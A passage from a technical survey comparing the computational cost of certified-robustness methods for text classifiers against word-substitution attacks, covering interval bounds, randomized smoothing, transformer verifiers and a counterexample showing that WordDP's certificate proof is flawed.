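LipsLev and CERT-ED differ even more in computation per input than in certified accuracy. LipsLev classifies a text in one pass through a small network. It then computes the certificate with almost no extra work by dividing the label's lead by the limit G, which is known in advance. CERT-ED, the deletion method of Huang and colleagues, classifies 1,000 shortened copies of a text to choose a label and another 4,000 to certify it.

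Training takes computation once per model, answering takes computation for every query, and each certificate takes more. A developer who only wants to know the certified accuracy on a test set computes the certificates once. A service that also wants to know whether someone has altered a text it has just received needs a certificate for every query. If the received text has a certificate and the attacker's changes are reversible, the unaltered original has the same label.

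A network certified by IBP or another deterministic verifier needs one forward pass per prediction. A smoothed classifier needs many, because its guarantee applies to the majority vote over randomly perturbed copies of the input. Running the base classifier only once saves time but loses the guarantee.

### Interval bounds on small networks

Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 film reviews with their CNN in 5 seconds, or 5 milliseconds per review. Their genetic attack took over 3 hours on the same reviews, more than 2,000 times as long.

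An IBP certificate takes about as much computation as a few ordinary forward passes. An affine layer needs two products with the weights instead of one, and multiplying two activations takes four multiplications instead of one. Certifying the same CNN with SAFER takes 5,000 forward passes.

Training takes longer with IBP than with SAFER. Jia and colleagues found that an IBP epoch, one run through the training data, took two to four times as long as an ordinary one. Ye and colleagues trained their IBP networks for 60 epochs on IMDB and 100 on Amazon, compared with 10 and 20 for SAFER. A SAFER epoch takes about as long as an ordinary one because each training step uses one random copy of each text. On IMDB, IBP training therefore took roughly 12 to 24 times as long as SAFER training.

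The compute SAFER saves in training over IBP is soon used up by answering queries. If a training step takes as much compute as three forward passes, and an IBP epoch as much as three ordinary epochs, SAFER saves about 13 million forward passes when training on 25,000 reviews. A smoothed classifier that draws 1,000 copies per query uses up this saving after about 13,000 queries.

### Estimates for BERT and a large language model

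The computing time for smoothing a transformer can be calculated from the size of the model and the speed of the GPU. BERT-base, the standard version, has about 85 million weights in its layers, not counting the table of word vectors, which only needs a lookup. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word), or 43.5 billion operations for a review of 256 tokens. Comparing and mixing the tokens in the attention layers adds about 2.4 billion, for a total of about 46 billion.

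A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's A100 from 2020, would need 2.3 seconds for 5,000 passes. Newer GPUs are several times as fast, but processing the copies one at a time would be much slower, because a single short text leaves most of the GPU idle.

A large language model with 8 billion weights would take about 4.8 trillion operations per pass, roughly a hundred times as many as BERT. This assumes a 44-token instruction before the review and a one-word answer.

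| Passes | Example | BERT-base | 8-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer without smoothing | 0.0005 s | 0.05 s |
| 1,000 | answer from RanMASK | 0.46 s | 48 s |
| 5,000 | certificate from SAFER | 2.3 s | 4 min |
| 100,000 | certificate from Text-CRS | 46 s | 80 min |

With BERT, this amount of computation is manageable. One GPU would take about 16 hours to certify all 25,000 IMDB test reviews with 5,000 copies each. Half a second of GPU time per answer is acceptable for many uses, although it is a thousand times what an ordinary answer takes.

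Smoothing every answer from a language model is hard to justify. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 35 minutes of GPU time for 5,000 passes. If the 8-billion-weight model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each label, it would need 2.7 times as many operations, and the time would rise by more than that because a model generates its tokens one after another. At an assumed price of one dollar per million input tokens, a service would pay $0.0003 for an ordinary answer, $0.30 for an answer from 1,000 copies, and $1.50 for a certificate from 5,000.

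Testing a smoothed classifier against attacks takes even more computation, because each variant the attack tries requires a new vote. With 1,000 copies per vote, an attack that tries 500 variants of a text takes 500,000 passes. To save time, Zeng and colleagues drew only 100 copies per vote in their attack tests.

### What slows down transformer verifiers

With deterministic verifiers for transformers, an answer takes one pass but a certificate is slow to compute, the opposite of smoothing. Using two Nvidia A6000 GPUs, Liu and colleagues measured how long CROWN-BaF and their own verifier, BuFFeT, took to find the largest certified radius around one word's vector. The table shows average times in seconds, with SST before the slash and Yelp after it.

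| Model | CROWN-BaF | BuFFeT, quick | BuFFeT, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.13 | 5.8 / 2.7 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 14.7 / 13.0 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 / 0.92 | 1.76 / 1.26 | 102 / 78 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 / 8.1 | 12.6 / 9.4 | 974 / 673 |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 / 2.3 | 5.3 / 3.3 | 281 / 175 |

Deeper models take much longer to certify. From one layer to six, CROWN-BaF's time grows about 190-fold on SST and 100-fold on Yelp. Shi and colleagues calculate that the number of matrices to compute grows with the square of the number of layers, which would explain only a factor of 36. Something else, perhaps limited memory, must also slow down the deeper models. If doubling the depth again to twelve layers, as in BERT-base, had the same effect as going from three to six, CROWN-BaF would need about two minutes per word on SST, and the slower BuFFeT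 would need more than two and a half hours.

The slower BuFFeT takes 34 to 97 times as long as CROWN-BaF because it recalculates the bounds after every adjustment of its planes. This ratio doesn't grow with depth. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from CROWN-BaF's planes instead of random ones, which could make many of the early steps unnecessary.

All these times include a search over many radii, so verifying a single fixed region would take less time. However, they are for only one word. Covering each position of a 30-word sentence separately on the six-layer SST model would take almost six minutes with CROWN-BaF and about eight hours with the slower BuFFeT.

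The number of matrices in a purely backward pass grows with the square of the text length because attention links every word to every other. CROWN-BaF makes this growth linear by using a forward pass through the attention layers. Shi and colleagues measured 24 to 26 seconds for this combined method on an Nvidia TITAN X GPU, 140 to 181 seconds for the purely backward version, and 12 to 15 seconds for the purely forward one, which has looser bounds. They had to shrink the networks' vectors by 75% to run the backward version.

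The linear growth depends on the attacker changing only a few words, because the forward pass expresses every activation as a function of the words that may change. In a network the size of BERT-base, a 256-token text has 256 × 768 = 196,608 activations after each layer. If one word may change, each bound is a function of 768 numbers, and storing a layer's lower and upper bounds takes about 1.2 gigabytes in single precision. If every word may change, each bound depends on 196,608 numbers and the same layer takes about 309 gigabytes, more than three times the combined memory of the two GPUs that Liu and colleagues used. There are four times as many attention scores, so their bounds would need 1.2 terabytes. A verifier can process these bounds in pieces, but that takes more time.

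BuFFeT (2026) runs on GPUs, but even its fast version takes 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as CROWN-BaF, so it doesn't make verifying full-sized transformers practical.

### When checking every variant takes less time

For a single replaced word, enumeration is often faster than these verifiers. A 30-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 240 variants with one replacement. If the attacker may use any of 50,000 words, there are 1.5 million variants. At 40 tokens per variant, the GPU assumed above could run all of these through BERT-base in under two minutes. The result is exact and covers actual words.

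For a 30-word input with eight synonyms per word, enumeration remains practical for up to three replacements, which give about 2.1 million variants and take under two and a half minutes. If the attacker can choose any of 50,000 words for each replacement, two replacements give about a trillion variants and would take over two years. If the attacker can replace any number of the words with synonyms, there are 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, variants.

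Verifiers are therefore worth using only if they work well against attacks that replace many words at once. Bonaert and colleagues tested DeepT on such attacks and found that enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as DeepT. At this ratio, a DeepT certificate for a sentence with a million variants would take as much computation as 1,000 to 10,000 forward passes, about the same as smoothing. But the transformers they tested were much smaller than the models that researchers have smoothed.

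### Reducing the cost of each vote

The random copies are independent, so a GPU can process hundreds of them in a batch, and eight GPUs can produce a vote in about an eighth of the time with the same total computation. BuFFeT, which is slower, benefits less from extra GPUs because each optimization step depends on the result of the previous one.

Short texts produce many identical copies, and each distinct copy needs only one pass. If each copy of a 19-word sentence shows four words, 5,000 draws contain about 2,800 distinct copies. Storing and reusing their labels cuts the number of passes by 44% without changing the vote.

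Deleting words also reduces the computation in each pass. With 90% of the words deleted, a 231-word IMDB review shrinks to about 23 words, while RanMASK's copies keep their full length. Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED is three times as fast as RanMASK. The speedup is much smaller than the tenfold reduction in length, perhaps because very short texts don't fully use a GPU and every pass has some fixed overhead.

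RanMASK could probably reduce computation by a similar amount. Its proof holds as long as each masked copy depends only on the visible words and their positions, so a transformer could process just those words, with their original position numbers, and skip the mask markers. The base classifier would need training on such inputs, and its accuracy might change.

Drawing fewer noisy copies saves the most computing time. CISS lost little certified accuracy when it used 300 copies instead of 30,000. By the estimate above, this cuts the time spent running BERT from about 14 seconds per review to about 0.14.

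### WordDP's thirtyfold speed-up

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger speedup over SAFER. With a one-layer LSTM, its method, WordDP, took 6.25 seconds per text on IMDB and 3.21 seconds on AG News, compared with 230.35 and 96.68 seconds for SAFER. These times include both prediction and certification.

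Differential privacy limits how much one record in a database can affect a randomized result. WordDP treats a text as the database and each word as a record. Its original form draws variants with up to L replaced words, favouring those with classifier scores close to the original text's. Calculating the exact probabilities would require a classifier pass for every possible variant, so WordDP instead draws n variants with equal probability and weights their scores afterwards, which takes n + 1 passes. It certifies the prediction if the top label's weighted score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's, where ε controls how strongly the weights favour similar scores.

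The speed-up probably comes more from the software than from the methods. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to calculating the overlaps between synonym sets. But a word's overlap doesn't depend on the text, so SAFER can calculate the overlaps once for the whole vocabulary and look them up. After that, SAFER needs n passes and WordDP needs n + 1. Running the LSTM can't explain the 230 seconds either. Assuming word vectors of 300 numbers, 5,000 passes through it take about 400 times less arithmetic than 5,000 passes through BERT.

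WordDP's certificate is also flawed because its proof assumes that the original and the attacked text have the same set of variants. This is generally false if L is smaller than the number of replaceable words.

Suppose "fine" is the only synonym of "good", "movie" is the only synonym of "film", and L = 1. The variants of "good film" are "good film", "fine film" and "good movie". If the classifier labels a text "positive" when it contains "good" and "negative" otherwise, it labels two of the three variants "positive". With ε = 0.1 the weights are nearly equal, so the top label's score is about twice the runner-up's. The condition requires only a factor of 1.22, so WordDP issues a certificate. The attacker then submits "fine film", whose variants are "fine film", "good film" and "fine movie". The classifier labels two of these three "negative", so the certificate was false.

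### CluCERT's shortcuts

Wang and colleagues' CluCERT method reduces the computation large language models must do. It first shortens the text, which takes one call but reduces the computation in every later call. It takes replacement words from WordNet and from words with similar vectors, whereas SelfDenoise needs a language model to fill the gaps in every copy. CluCERT also groups the copies before classifying them, so the language model labels only the largest group.

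CluCERT must save a lot of time by avoiding a text-generation call for each copy, and the paper reports better efficiency than earlier certified methods. However, the steps that save this time also leave the gaps in its guarantee described earlier, so CluCERT's speed can't count as faster certification.

Even with these shortcuts, the number of calls is still high. At 1,000 copies per text, a test set of 2,000 texts produces two million copies, minus those that the grouping removes.

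### Certifying only selected texts

Before drawing any copies, a service can often determine that a certificate is impossible. SAFER's q depends only on the synonym table and the words of the text, and if q is 0.5 or more, even a unanimous vote cannot produce a certificate. RanMASK's limit depends only on the text length, the masking rate and the word budget, so a service can also check it in advance.

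The service can also use the votes for the ordinary answer to decide whether to attempt a certificate. Suppose a certificate requires a vote share above 60%, and 520 of the 1,000 prediction copies agree on the label. The true share is then almost certainly too low, and the service can skip the other 5,000 passes. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because any certificate still comes from a fresh sample. When the vote is very clear, the betting method described earlier can stop after a few dozen copies or fewer.

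With deterministic verifiers, a service can run CROWN-BaF on every text and use the slower BuFFeT only where CROWN-BaF fails. Both verifiers examine the same network, so a certificate from either is valid for that network's answers. Suppose both verify a fixed region, BuFFeT takes 80 times as long as CROWN-BaF, and CROWN-BaF certifies 60% of the texts. The average time per text is then 33 times that of CROWN-BaF alone, compared with 80 times if BuFFeT runs on every text.

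Switching between different classifiers is riskier. A service might use a small CNN whenever IBP certifies the text, and smoothed BERT otherwise. The IBP certificate proves that the CNN gives every permitted variant the same label, but not that IBP can certify each variant. An attacker could therefore choose a variant that the service passes to BERT, which may give it a different label. A certificate for the whole system would also have to cover the choice of classifier.

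### Costs by method

The times in the table come from different hardware and tasks. The CROWN-BaF and BuFFeT times are for one word position on SST, using models with one to six layers. Both methods compute a radius instead of a certificate against a synonym table.

| Method | Passes per answer | Cost per certificate | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Jia and colleagues) | 1 | 5 ms per film review with a CNN | small CNN, LSTM and attention networks |
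| LipsLev | 1 | almost nothing beyond the answer | small CNN |
| CROWN-BaF | 1 | 0.06–11.4 s | 12-layer transformer with small vectors; TinyBERT |
| BuFFeT, quick | 1 | 0.09–12.6 s | 6-layer transformer; TinyBERT |
| BuFFeT, slower | 1 | 5.8–974 s | 6-layer transformer; TinyBERT |
| DeepT | 1 | 1/100 to 1/1,000 of the time for enumeration | 12-layer transformer with small vectors |
| SAFER | 5,000, shared with the certificate | 5,000 passes | BERT |
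| RanMASK | 1,000 (100 in attack tests) | 5,000 more passes | RoBERTa; ChatGPT-3.5 in CluCERT's tests |
| CERT-ED | 1,000 | 4,000 more passes, on shortened texts | RoBERTa |
| WordDP (flawed proof) | n + 1, shared with the certificate | 3.2–6.3 s | one-layer LSTM |
| CluCERT (flawed proof) | a vote over many copies | up to 1,000 calls, plus one to shorten the text | ChatGPT-3.5 |
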